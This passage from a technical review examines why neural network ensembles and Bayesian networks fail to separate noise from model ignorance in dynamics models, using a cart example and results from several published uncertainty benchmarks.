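The slope is negative when $s$ is below $E$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $s = E$. Now write the next state as $f + w$, where $f$ is the true average and $w$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise averages to zero, so the cross term drops out of the square:

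$$s = \sigma^2 + (f - \mu)^2$$

For the cart, the sum is 0.04 + 0.09. The loss depends only on this sum, so training cannot separate the two terms.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, base much of their case against current uncertainty estimates on this formula. They add that the error can occur even when the model class is large enough. With limited data, weight penalties, early stopping and dropout cause a network that could fit the true function to learn a smoother one.

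Their test problem has a single input. Below 0.4 the true function oscillates quickly and has almost no noise, and above 0.4 it is smooth but noisy. A deep ensemble fit a smooth curve through the oscillations and treated the resulting errors as noise, while its members' predictions differed little. The aleatoric estimate was therefore too high and the epistemic estimate too low in the region where more learning would have helped most. Going from 50 training points to 500 improved the noise estimate in the smooth region, but the networks kept overestimating the noise in the oscillating region.

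### Why the mean can stay wrong

Further training does not always correct a poor mean. The gradient of the likelihood loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu - x')/\sigma^2$, so a large predicted variance weakens the correction. Seitzer et al. (2022) show in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that this can stall learning.

In one experiment, a network was trained on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error as the loss, the network reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates. With the likelihood loss, it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million updates, and changing the optimiser, hyperparameters or architecture did not help.

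Early in training, the network's fit was close to a straight line. A flat line through the curve leaves a mean squared error of about 0.08, and a predicted variance that matches this error is 800 times the true noise variance. Errors above and below the line roughly balance, so training does little to bend it. Once the network starts to fit one stretch of the curve, its predicted variance there shrinks, and that stretch gains weight relative to the rest.

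For a cart, the badly fitted stretch might be the moment it hits a wall. Suppose the network's error is 1 cm on the open floor and 50 cm near the wall, and its predicted variances match the squared errors, at 0.0001 and 0.25 m². Under squared error, the gradient on the predicted mean is 50 times as large for a recording near the wall as for one on the open floor. The likelihood loss divides each error by its variance, which gives 0.01/0.0001 = 100 on the open floor and 0.5/0.25 = 2 near the wall, so the open-floor gradient is now 50 times as large. This has the same effect as training on fewer recordings of the wall. In the sine experiment, the effective chance of drawing a given badly fitted point fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

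The correction that Seitzer and colleagues propose is called β-NLL. It multiplies each recording's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients, since otherwise the network could lower the loss by shrinking the factor. The gradient on the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu - x'}{\sigma^{2 - 2\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as squared error would. At $\beta = 0.5$ the error is divided by the standard deviation, so in the example, recordings from the open floor and the wall influence the mean's training equally. That setting generally gave the best balance between accuracy and likelihood, and the method fitted the sine curve well for a range of $\beta$ values.

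Down-weighting is sometimes right. If one floor has ten times the noise variance of another, a recording from it carries a tenth of the information about the mean and should get a tenth of the weight. But a large error looks the same whether it comes from noise or from a collision that the network hasn't learned yet. On a dynamics dataset called ObjectSlide, Seitzer and colleagues found that a network trained with the likelihood loss predicted easy recordings very accurately but treated a fraction of the rest as noisy. Those were the most important recordings to model, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

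Jiménez and colleagues object that β-NLL leaves the bias in the noise estimate. They are right about the formula, since at a fixed mean the corrected loss still has its minimum at $s = E$. An older remedy, which trains the mean alone before training the variance, leaves the same bias. Both methods can shrink $(f - \mu)^2$, sometimes greatly, as with the sine curve, but the noise estimate still includes any error that remains.

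### Variance outputs far from the data

The variance output has no errors to match at states without recordings. Many networks output the logarithm of the variance, so a modest drift in the output changes the variance enormously. If the log variance keeps rising by 1 for every metre beyond the last recording, the predicted variance is about 22,000 times as large after 10 m. If it falls at that rate, the predicted noise practically disappears.

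One ensemble member that predicts far too much noise can ruin the aleatoric estimate for the whole ensemble. Suppose four members predict a noise variance of 0.04 for some state and the fifth predicts 4. The average is 0.83, so a disagreement of 0.02 between the members' mean predictions looks negligible, even though the agent has never visited that state.

Chua and colleagues limit the damage by bounding the log variance $v$ with a smooth function:

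$$v \leftarrow v_{\max} - \mathrm{softplus}(v_{\max} - v), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$$

Far below the maximum, softplus returns almost exactly its input, so $v$ barely changes. Far above it, softplus is close to zero and $v$ stays near $v_{\max}$. A mirror-image step enforces a minimum. The network learns both bounds, and a small penalty keeps them close to the range of variances it predicts on the training data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly. The bounds keep the estimate within a plausible range, but its value inside that range is still arbitrary. On gravel rougher than any floor in the recordings, the maximum would even be too low for the network to predict the correct variance.

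### Learned noise in a system without any

If a system has no noise, any noise variance a model predicts must be model error. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, studied such a case with networks that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. The training energies come from quantum-chemical calculations, which give the same answer every time. They trained ensembles of ten networks with mean and variance outputs on 5,000 compute-intensive calculations. In some runs, they first pretrained the networks on 50,000 calculations that took less compute.

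The learned aleatoric variance was above zero, although the true value was zero. On new shapes of familiar molecules at low energies, the disagreement was typically 0.39 times the predicted noise variance without pretraining and 0.59 times with it. The variance split therefore counted roughly 72% of the total variance as aleatoric without pretraining and 63% with it.

The predicted noise variance, supposedly irreducible, also helped identify which data to collect. Tolloso and colleagues used the ensembles to choose 500 new configurations from a pool of 2,500 higher-energy ones. Choosing by predicted noise variance beat choosing at random, which should not happen if it measures noise that no data can remove. Without pretraining, choosing by ensemble disagreement lowered the error by about 0.8 meV per atom more than choosing by predicted noise did, but with pretraining the two methods were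 indistinguishable.

The predicted noise in the cases so far was too high, but it can also be far too low on unseen data. The variance output is trained on errors from the training set, which shrink as the network fits that set more closely. By the end of the fine-tuning on computationally demanding calculations, squared errors were on average about 80 times the predicted noise variance for unseen molecules and 200 times for high-energy configurations. Ensembles trained from scratch reached about 14 and 70 times. Stopping early avoided most of this. Tolloso and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best likelihood on validation data, which for pretrained networks came after only one to three passes through the new data. The average relative gap between squared error and predicted noise variance at high energies was then 6.7 instead of about 200.

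They also tried to correct the variances afterwards by fitting a rising curve from predicted variance to squared error on validation data. For familiar energies, this more than halved the calibration error of the total variance. For high energies, it raised the error from 1.6 to 6.4 without pretraining and from 3.0 to 8.1 with it. The curve stays flat beyond the largest variance in the validation data, so it can't produce the larger variances that high-energy configurations need.

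An identity in their appendix shows where such overconfidence comes from. The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their mean plus their disagreement. If the five cart predictions range from 0.8 to 1.2 m and the cart always ends up at exactly 1.3 m, the members' squared errors average 0.11, which is 0.09 for the ensemble's mean plus 0.02 for disagreement. If every variance output matched its own network's error, the aleatoric estimate would be 0.11. Adding the disagreement gives a total of 0.13, which exceeds the mean's squared error by 0.04 because the disagreement is counted twice. An ensemble with accurate variance outputs therefore overestimates its squared error whenever its members disagree, so a total that is too small must come from variance outputs that are too small.

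Simulated robots usually follow deterministic equations as well. If their designers add no noise and the network receives the full state, any noise variance it learns is error of this kind.

### Bayesian networks with a latent input

Training can also mix the two estimates in a Bayesian network with a latent input $z$, the kind that can represent the canoe's two outcomes. The network's weights represent ignorance and $z$ represents noise, but training must infer both from the same recordings.

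Of the divergence settings that Depeweg and colleagues tried, only $\alpha = 1$ split the uncertainty much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, and that method took 700,000 samples even for their small networks. As they lowered $\alpha$, with the model, data and formulas unchanged, the latent input accounted for more of the uncertainty. Close to standard variational inference ($\alpha = 0$), the epistemic part vanished. Their earlier policy experiments had worked well with $\alpha = 0.5$, so good control does not show that the split is accurate.

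The drifting cart shows how this can happen. Let the displacement be $y_i = d + z_i + \epsilon_i$, where the gusts $z_i$ have variance 0.03 and the bumps $\epsilon_i$ have variance 0.01. With a flat prior on the drift $d$, its exact posterior variance is $0.04/n$. But $d$ and the gusts are correlated under the posterior, since a larger drift would mean weaker gusts. Standard variational inference usually ignores such correlations. For a Gaussian posterior, this method assigns each quantity the variance that quantity would have if all the others were known. The drift's variance is then $0.01/n$, as if the cart had measured every gust, although it has no wind sensor.

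After 100 recordings, the estimated epistemic variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.0004. The noise estimate for a new displacement is still 0.04, because predictions draw the gust from its prior. If gusts made up 0.039 of the noise and bumps only 0.001, the epistemic estimate would be 40 times too small. The setting $\alpha = 1$ is based on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is smallest when the approximation gives the drift its exact variance. A real network's posterior isn't Gaussian, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

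Even a perfect fit to the recordings can hide an error in the dynamics. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, begin with a network of one hidden unit. Where the unit is linear, its output is $W(x + z)$. Read $x$ as the push of the cart's motor and $z$ as a gust that acts like an extra push. For any positive number $C$, replace the weight and every gust with

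$$\hat{W} = \frac{W}{C}, \qquad \hat{z} = (C - 1)x + Cz$$

The two explanations give the same output, since $\hat{W}(x + \hat{z}) = W(x + z)$, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one is correct. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

The prior can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose the pushes have a mean square of 3, the gusts have a variance of 1, and $C = 0.75$. The replacement gusts then have a mean square of $0.0625 \times 3 + 0.5625 \times 1 = 0.75$. They are smaller than the true gusts, so the prior on $z$ gives them a higher log density, by 0.125 nats for each recording. The prior on the weight counts only once, however many recordings there are, so with enough data the wrong explanation has the higher posterior density.

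Yacoby and colleagues prove this for any bounded prior on the weight, provided the mean square of the inputs exceeds the variance of the latent input. They also extend the argument to networks with a full hidden layer.

The error shows up in new predictions, where the gust comes from the prior and can no longer compensate. The model predicts that each push will move the cart a third further than it does, and its variance due to gusts is 78% too high. The error can also be detected in the training data, though, because the fitted gusts are correlated with the motor's push, while the model assumes the two are uncorrelated.

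The theorem concerns the most probable combination of weight and gusts, not the whole posterior. In this example, averaging over the gusts before comparing weights would solve the problem, because the average response to a push determines $W$. For general networks, it isn't known whether the posterior over the weights converges to the truth, and Yacoby and colleagues found that approximating it separately is also hard. Their method still uses variational inference, but constrains the fitted latent inputs during training to stay independent of the observed inputs and follow their prior, as the model assumes. It gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than the standard methods on a range of synthetic and real datasets.

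### What disagreement between members estimates

A trained network depends on the recordings it happened to get and on the random seed. The law of total variance divides the variance of its predictions accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(\mu)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{data}}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}[\mu]\right)$$

When all members train on the same recordings, their disagreement estimates only the part due to seeds.

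How much this leaves out depends on the problem. In Jain and Bates's classification tasks, the mutual information due to data was 0.21 times that due to seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.55 times on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. Ordinary deep ensembles captured 83% to 94% of the seed part. Together, these figures suggest that the ensembles captured between half and four fifths of the data and seed parts combined.

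Jain and Bates conclude that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data. That makes sense for a classifier that uses the averaged prediction. But for an agent exploring a room, averaging over more seeds removes some prediction error without adding any information about the floor.

For regression, Jiménez and colleagues built a reference by drawing 20 datasets from their test problem and training ten networks on each. The table compares the variance across these networks with the epistemic estimates of several methods, each trained on a single dataset. Bias is the average deviation of the predictions from the true function.

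| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

The deep ensemble recovered about a sixth of the reference variance at 100 points and a third at 500. It doesn't vary the training data, but that can't fully explain the shortfall, because Jiménez and colleagues also report that seeds account for most of the reference variance at almost every input. The bootstrap ensemble, which does vary the data, did no better. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave about 50 times the reference variance at 100 points, which they attribute to a failure to learn the function. A posterior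 under a broad prior can also legitimately have a larger variance than the variance across datasets, so the reference is a fairer test for ensembles than for Bayesian methods.

None of these variances includes the error that all networks share. At 500 points the deep ensemble's bias was 0.100, so its squared bias was 0.010, two and a half times the disagreement. Regularisation widens the gap between disagreement and error. Suppose the cart's drift is 0.3 m per second, and a penalty pulls the estimate towards zero as strongly as four extra recordings of zero displacement would. With four real recordings, the estimate is then half the average displacement. It is 15 cm too low on average, so its expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.025. But its variance across datasets falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, so an engineer who watched only the disagreement would think the model had improved.

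Repeated sampling from the truth is impossible on real systems, but a large archive of recordings can stand in for it. Jiménez and colleagues cut one real dataset into 100 separate parts of 12,067 observations and trained five networks on each. This measures the variance of a network trained on one part, but not its bias. The variance is normally larger than that of a network trained on the whole dataset.

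### Averaging hides disagreement

Epistemic collapse is a drop in the epistemic estimate that no new data justify. The simplest way to produce it is to average the members' predictions in groups, then measure disagreement between the group averages. If independent members have a disagreement of 0.02, averages over groups of 64 have a disagreement of about 0.02/64, or 0.0003. Kirsch demonstrated this with networks trained on four points from a noisy sine curve. As the size of each of the ten groups rose from 1 to 64 networks, the disagreement between groups shrank, even far from the four points. Groups of random forests, which aren't neural networks, behaved the same way.

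Kirsch uses the chain rule for mutual information to write an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between groups of models plus disagreement within them. Anyone who treats each group as a single model will count the disagreement within groups as noise, even though it is still epistemic uncertainty. For the cart on the smooth floor, they would label almost all of the total variance of 0.06 as aleatoric.

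Kirsch suggests that a wide network does something similar internally, because its layers average over many units. If so, an ensemble of wide networks is in effect an ensemble of ensembles. It would lose more than an explicit ensemble of ensembles does, because each network outputs only one mean, and its variance output may not reflect the spread behind that mean.

The evidence on width comes from image classifiers. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the epistemic estimates of Bayesian deep networks shrink as the networks grow, even with little training data, but did not establish the cause. Kirsch repeated their experiment on handwritten digits with ensembles of ten networks. As the hidden layers widened, mutual information fell on digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of house numbers, while accuracy on digits stayed about the same.

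Wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, because that task depends only on how the inputs are ranked, and the ranking survived. But Fellaji and Pennerath reported that networks trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. When the ranking survives, a collapse in disagreement might not affect an agent that uses it to rank candidate actions, but an agent that stops exploring once disagreement falls below a fixed threshold would stop too early.

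To test for internal averaging, Kirsch took one of the widest digit networks and trained masks that each switch off a different part of it. The ten resulting sub-networks had nearly the same mutual information as a real ensemble of that width. This is weak evidence for internal averaging, because training rewarded the masks for differing from one another, which made some diversity inevitable. The ensemble they matched also had reduced mutual information. Kirsch says the result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it.

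Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which every random start leads to the same predictor, but calls the link speculative. Disagreement would disappear everywhere only if the networks also started with outputs near zero. Otherwise, the function a very wide network computes before training is random, and training removes this randomness at the data but generally leaves it in place farther away.

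In dynamics models, explicit averaging is certain to cause collapse because the effect follows from arithmetic, and Kirsch's sine experiment confirms it for regression. Collapse with increasing width is plausible but untested in the evidence here. An engineer can check for it by training ensembles of several widths on the same recordings. If disagreement falls as width increases but prediction error on new recordings stays level, the fall has little to do with knowledge of the system.

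### Limits that come from the number of members

An ensemble classifier with few members cannot produce some combinations of the two entropy measures. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which ones. Suppose five members predict whether the cart will hit a wall, and each is completely certain. The aleatoric part is then zero, and the mutual information depends only on the vote. It is 0 nats if the vote is unanimous, 0.50 if it splits four to one, and 0.67 if it splits three to two. Values in between are possible only if some member is less than certain, which raises the aleatoric part.

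The lowest aleatoric value for a given total comes from leaving all members but one certain. If the remaining member gives the less likely outcome a probability $s$, the aleatoric part is its entropy divided by the number of members:

$$\frac{-s\log s - (1 - s)\log(1 - s)}{N} \le \frac{\log 2}{N}$$

The two measures constrain each other whenever the aleatoric part is at most $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.14 nats for an ensemble of five and 0.07 for an ensemble of ten. Christensen and colleagues prove that this configuration is the best one for two classes. For more than two classes, this is a conjecture, which their simulations support.

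The constraint is tightest when the ensemble's predictions are confident. Suppose four members give a collision zero probability and the fifth gives it 10%. The total entropy is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 epistemic. This is the largest epistemic share that five predictions with that total can have. With five members and two classes, the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part whenever the total is below about 0.26 nats.

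This helps explain collapse in large classifiers, which tend to be very confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. As size increased, both measures fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% in the largest model. Adding ensemble members raised that share, even after they corrected for the downward bias of small ensembles. Larger models were also more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images, so part of the fall in uncertainty may have been justified. Christensen and colleagues present the constraint as only one contributor to collapse.

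This constraint doesn't apply to networks with Gaussian outputs. Two members that both predict a noise variance of 0.000001 can have means any distance apart, so every combination of noise variance and disagreement is possible. Mutual information can also take any value from zero up to its upper bound of $\log N$ at any noise level, since moving the means apart raises it smoothly. The constraint applies again when a dynamics model also predicts a discrete event, such as whether a robot has fallen over or a gripper has caught its object. If five members all give the robot a probability near 1 of staying upright, most of their uncertainty will be classified as aleatoric, even if it remains only because the training data contained too few falls.

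## Experiments that test whether the estimates separate

Controlled experiments can measure the size of these faults, which varies from one network to another. The tester retrains the model with more data at the same noise level, or with more noise and the same amount of data, and checks which estimate changes. More data should lower the epistemic estimate, and the aleatoric estimate should settle at the true noise level. More noise should raise the aleatoric estimate by the amount added. Disagreement should also rise in proportion to the noise, as the drifting cart's epistemic variance did, while mutual information should stay the same.

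Everything else has to stay fixed, including settings that seem unrelated to uncertainty. Young analyses an ensemble of linear models with more weights than recordings. Training fits the data exactly but doesn't change the random initial weights in directions that the data don't constrain. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of $\alpha$ and the prior has one of $\tau$, the disagreement is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the exact posterior variance. Doubling the initial scale therefore quadruples the disagreement on the same data. Where the data do determine the weights, longer training reduces the disagreement towards zero. A comparison between two datasets is fair only if both ensembles start at the same scale and train for the same number of updates.

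### Why a correlation proves little

A quicker test, which needs no retraining, is to compute both estimates for many inputs to one model and check whether they rise and fall together. The usual measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 when both estimates rank the inputs in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Suppose the cart has 100 recordings on each of ten patches of floor, some rougher than others. Noise slows learning, so the true epistemic variance on each patch is a hundredth of the noise variance there. Perfect estimates of the two variances would therefore have a rank correlation of 1 across the patches. Mutual information would be the same on all ten patches, so noise alone would not make the two terms of the entropy split correlate. They would also correlate, however, if the agent had recorded the rough patches less often.

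De Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, prove a general version of this point. If the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. But a useless method that reports total uncertainty under both labels also produces highly correlated estimates, so a high correlation can't distinguish it from an accurate method. A low correlation also proves little, because an estimate made of random numbers would be uncorrelated with the other estimate.

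### Correlated estimates in image classifiers

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (NeurIPS 2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and compared them on thirteen tasks, such as spotting wrong predictions and detecting corrupted images. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, which the entropy split can divide into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. On the image dataset ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. A second split, based on Bregman divergences (a family that includes squared error and the KL divergence), gave similar results.

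Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer training examples in the regions where images are ambiguous. They put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, based on comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images. But this disagreement is a rough measure of aleatoric uncertainty. When they used it to score how well each method captures aleatoric uncertainty, almost every method had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. Since 0.45 is about as high as any method scored, the true overlap between the two uncertainties could be larger. The correlations above 0.78 are suspicious, but they don't show how much of the overlap is error.

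One pair of estimates did separate. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. Its output was also unrelated to annotator disagreement. It was the best method at detecting corrupted images, but it had an unfair advantage because its training used corruptions of the same severity as the test. The advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

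### Changing the data and the labels

De Jong and colleagues manipulated the uncertainties directly. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings, and ran three experiments on each:

- They trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data grow, and the aleatoric estimate should stay level.
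- They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The aleatoric estimate should rise, and the epistemic estimate should hardly move.
- They left one class out of training and tested whether each estimate could pick out its images. Only the epistemic estimate should be able to.

No method separated the two estimates in the third experiment. With a deep ensemble and the entropy split on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate scored 0.701 at picking out the missing class and the aleatoric estimate scored 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the networks map unfamiliar images onto the same internal features as familiar ones, which no split could undo. They left this experiment out of their summary score.

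That score, the disentanglement error, uses the correlation $r$ between a model's confidence (the negative of its uncertainty estimate) and its accuracy as the data or the noise changes. With subscripts $a$ and $e$ for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, it is

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{1}{4}\left(|r_a^{\text{data}}| + |1 - r_e^{\text{data}}| + |1 - r_a^{\text{noise}}| + |r_e^{\text{noise}}|\right)$$

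The published formula omits the factor of a quarter, but the scores only make sense as averages, because the first and last terms for the entropy split alone sum to at least about 1.1, which is higher than any score in the paper.

The table shows averages over the four datasets, and lower values are better. DropConnect switches off single weights instead of whole units, and Flipout is a form of variational inference. With Gaussian logits, an alternative to the entropy split, the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class score before turning the scores into probabilities.

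| Method | Gaussian logits | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at test time | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.437 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.590 | 0.409 |

A deep ensemble with the entropy split has the best average score (lower is better), but its lead over Flipout is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.04 for each. On CIFAR-10 alone, it was the worst of the four methods with that split. A method that reported total uncertainty as both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimate would score 0.5 if total uncertainty followed accuracy perfectly in both experiments, because two terms would be exactly right and two completely wrong. The ensemble's average is only 0.09 better than that, and its score on the brain recordings, 0.581, is worse.

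Gaussian logits never averaged below 0.5 because of how it defines its epistemic estimate, which is the entropy of the class probabilities after the members' disagreement has spread out the scores. If every member predicts 50–50 for a fair coin, the disagreement is zero, but the "epistemic" estimate is still one bit. Shuffling labels pushes all the probabilities towards equality, so both estimates rise together.

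The entropy split did better with shuffled labels. Its epistemic estimate stayed fairly low on CIFAR-10, although its correlation with accuracy across datasets was still about 0.6. The problem in the other experiment was the aleatoric estimate, which rose on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew. De Jong and colleagues had trained longer on smaller datasets so that every network received the same number of updates. With 1% of the data, that meant 10,000 passes through 500 images, enough for a network to memorise the labels and become too confident. When they didn't extend the training, the error reversed, because networks with little data underfitted and their aleatoric estimates went up.

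They later repeated the first two experiments on ImageNet, using ensembles of three networks, four dataset sizes and four levels of label noise. Mutual information, the epistemic half of the entropy split, worked well here. Label noise changed it much less than two alternatives, one based on variance and the other on the average KL divergence between ensemble members. The aleatoric half still changed with the size of the dataset.

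### Reconciling the two studies

Mucsányi and colleagues compare images within one trained model and find near-total overlap between the two estimates on ImageNet. De Jong and colleagues compare averages across retrained models and find that the epistemic estimate changes little with noise. These results are compatible. Suppose three images have aleatoric estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and epistemic estimates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If label noise doubles the aleatoric estimates and leaves the epistemic estimates unchanged, as they ideally should be, the rank correlation between the two is 1 both before and after.

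The two studies also trained their networks differently. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks and used all of ImageNet, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty to detect. De Jong and colleagues started from random weights and withheld data.

An agent compares states within one model, so a test of its estimates needs to do the same and also make a known change, and each study does only one of these. Mucsányi and colleagues compare images within one model. De Jong and colleagues know what they changed, so an estimate that moves the wrong way is evidence of a fault, but they average over the whole dataset and acknowledge that this shows little about whether the estimates are right at a particular state.

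The correlation between estimates also doesn't show whether they are useful. In active learning, the epistemic estimate ought to be the better guide to which examples to label, as it was for the 2018 networks with a latent input. But in *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a broad benchmark of classifiers in which choosing by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing by epistemic uncertainty on tabular data, and did at least as well on CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, most methods also failed to beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels help most. De Jong and colleagues had warned against using active learning to judge how well a method separates the two uncertainties, because a good aleatoric estimate can be closer to the true epistemic uncertainty than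 a bad epistemic estimate is.

### Regression with known noise

Regression tests apply more directly to dynamics models, which predict continuous quantities. These tests are also easier to control because the tester can add noise of a chosen size to the outcomes.

Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, trained ensembles of ten networks on points from straight lines and on simulated images of galaxies. They added Gaussian noise to either the inputs or the outputs, scaled so that the resulting noise in the output had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. They counted a noise estimate as right if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the predictions across the test set. The predicted noise increased with the true noise in every set-up, but the ensembles got its size right in only seven of the twelve. Evidential regression, a method in which a single network predicts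 a distribution over means and variances, got it right in two of twelve. The criterion favours erratic networks, because widely scattered predictions meet it more easily. The study tests only the aleatoric estimate, and only with noise of constant size.

Testing whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires noise that varies with the state. When the noise is the same everywhere, differences in total uncertainty between states are mainly epistemic, so even an estimate that doesn't separate the two can identify the states where epistemic uncertainty is high. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this with an ensemble of probabilistic networks.

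Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested networks on a problem that resembles a dynamics model, with varying noise whose true level is known. The networks predict how a simulated material responds to deformation, which depends on its whole loading history. The training sets ranged from 50 to 1,000 sequences. Ensembles, dropout networks and sampling-based Bayesian networks that learned the mean and variance together all overestimated the noise and gave epistemic intervals that were too wide. These networks became competitive only above about 600 sequences.

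Yi and Bessa's alternative trains one network for the mean, then a second for the variance of the remaining errors, and finally a Bayesian network that takes this variance as given. The second and third steps can be repeated. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true noise distributions. Both columns use the three-step procedure and differ only in the loss for the variance network. The Gamma loss models squared errors with a Gamma distribution, which is exact when the predicted mean is correct and the noise is Gaussian.

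| Training sequences | Gamma loss | β-NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0210 | 0.0426 |
| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.0317 |
| 400 | 0.0094 | 0.0173 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0104 |

The true noise was the same throughout, so a perfect aleatoric estimate would have scored zero in every row. Some error is unavoidable with few recordings, and any bias in the fitted mean still carries over to the variance network. The three-step procedure lowered the epistemic estimate's calibration error from 0.176 to 0.135 at 50 sequences, but only from 0.022 to 0.020 at 1,000. It helps most when data are scarce, as they are when an agent starts exploring.

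Yi and Bessa found that, even with this procedure, both estimates rose on photographs that differed systematically from the training data, when only the epistemic estimate should have risen. De Jong and colleagues found the same failure with the missing class.

*Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which models the ageing of insulation material, reports a more favourable result. As the noise in the temperature and load measurements rose to 6%, the aleatoric estimate grew and the epistemic estimate stayed fairly stable. A stable epistemic estimate is correct only if the noise did not degrade what the model had learned about the physics. If the training data had contained the same noise, epistemic variance should have risen somewhat.

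The numbers from classifiers should not be applied to these models. Class probabilities link the two entropy measures in ways that Gaussian predictions don't, particularly in small ensembles. Results don't transfer reliably even between image datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on nine of their thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below 0.5 with the ranking on ImageNet. The pattern of faults does recur in regression, however. Jiménez and colleagues, as well as Yi and Bessa, found that noise estimates depended on how well the network had learned the mean, much as the classifiers' aleatoric estimates depended on the amount of data.

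### Tests on dynamics models

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released code of RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. It has five ensemble members, each with a mean and a variance output, and its developers had written that the variance captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively. Singh found that the training loss makes this impossible. The code draws a random prediction $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a standard Gaussian number, and penalises its squared error. On average, the penalty is

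$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[(x' - \mu - \sigma\epsilon)^2\right] = (x' - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the system is. Singh confirmed the collapse on synthetic data with known noise. The robot's policy was unaffected, because the code uses only the disagreement when it penalises uncertain predictions. But anyone who used the variance output as a safety margin would have had no margin at all, and a single training run with injected noise is enough to catch this.

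The disagreement among the five members ranked the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in hundred-step forecasts, but it was too small even for a single step. The members share most of their network, so they can differ only in how they use the shared part's output. Singh's data come from one robot with one gait.

Disagreement may also rank errors well only in familiar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines five models that predict compressed image features. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. In a follow-up, the relationship weakened as either the starting situation or the later actions moved away from the training data. An agent that explores also moves away from its training data, so a test that uses only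 held-out recordings from the usual policy would overestimate how well disagreement ranks errors during exploration.

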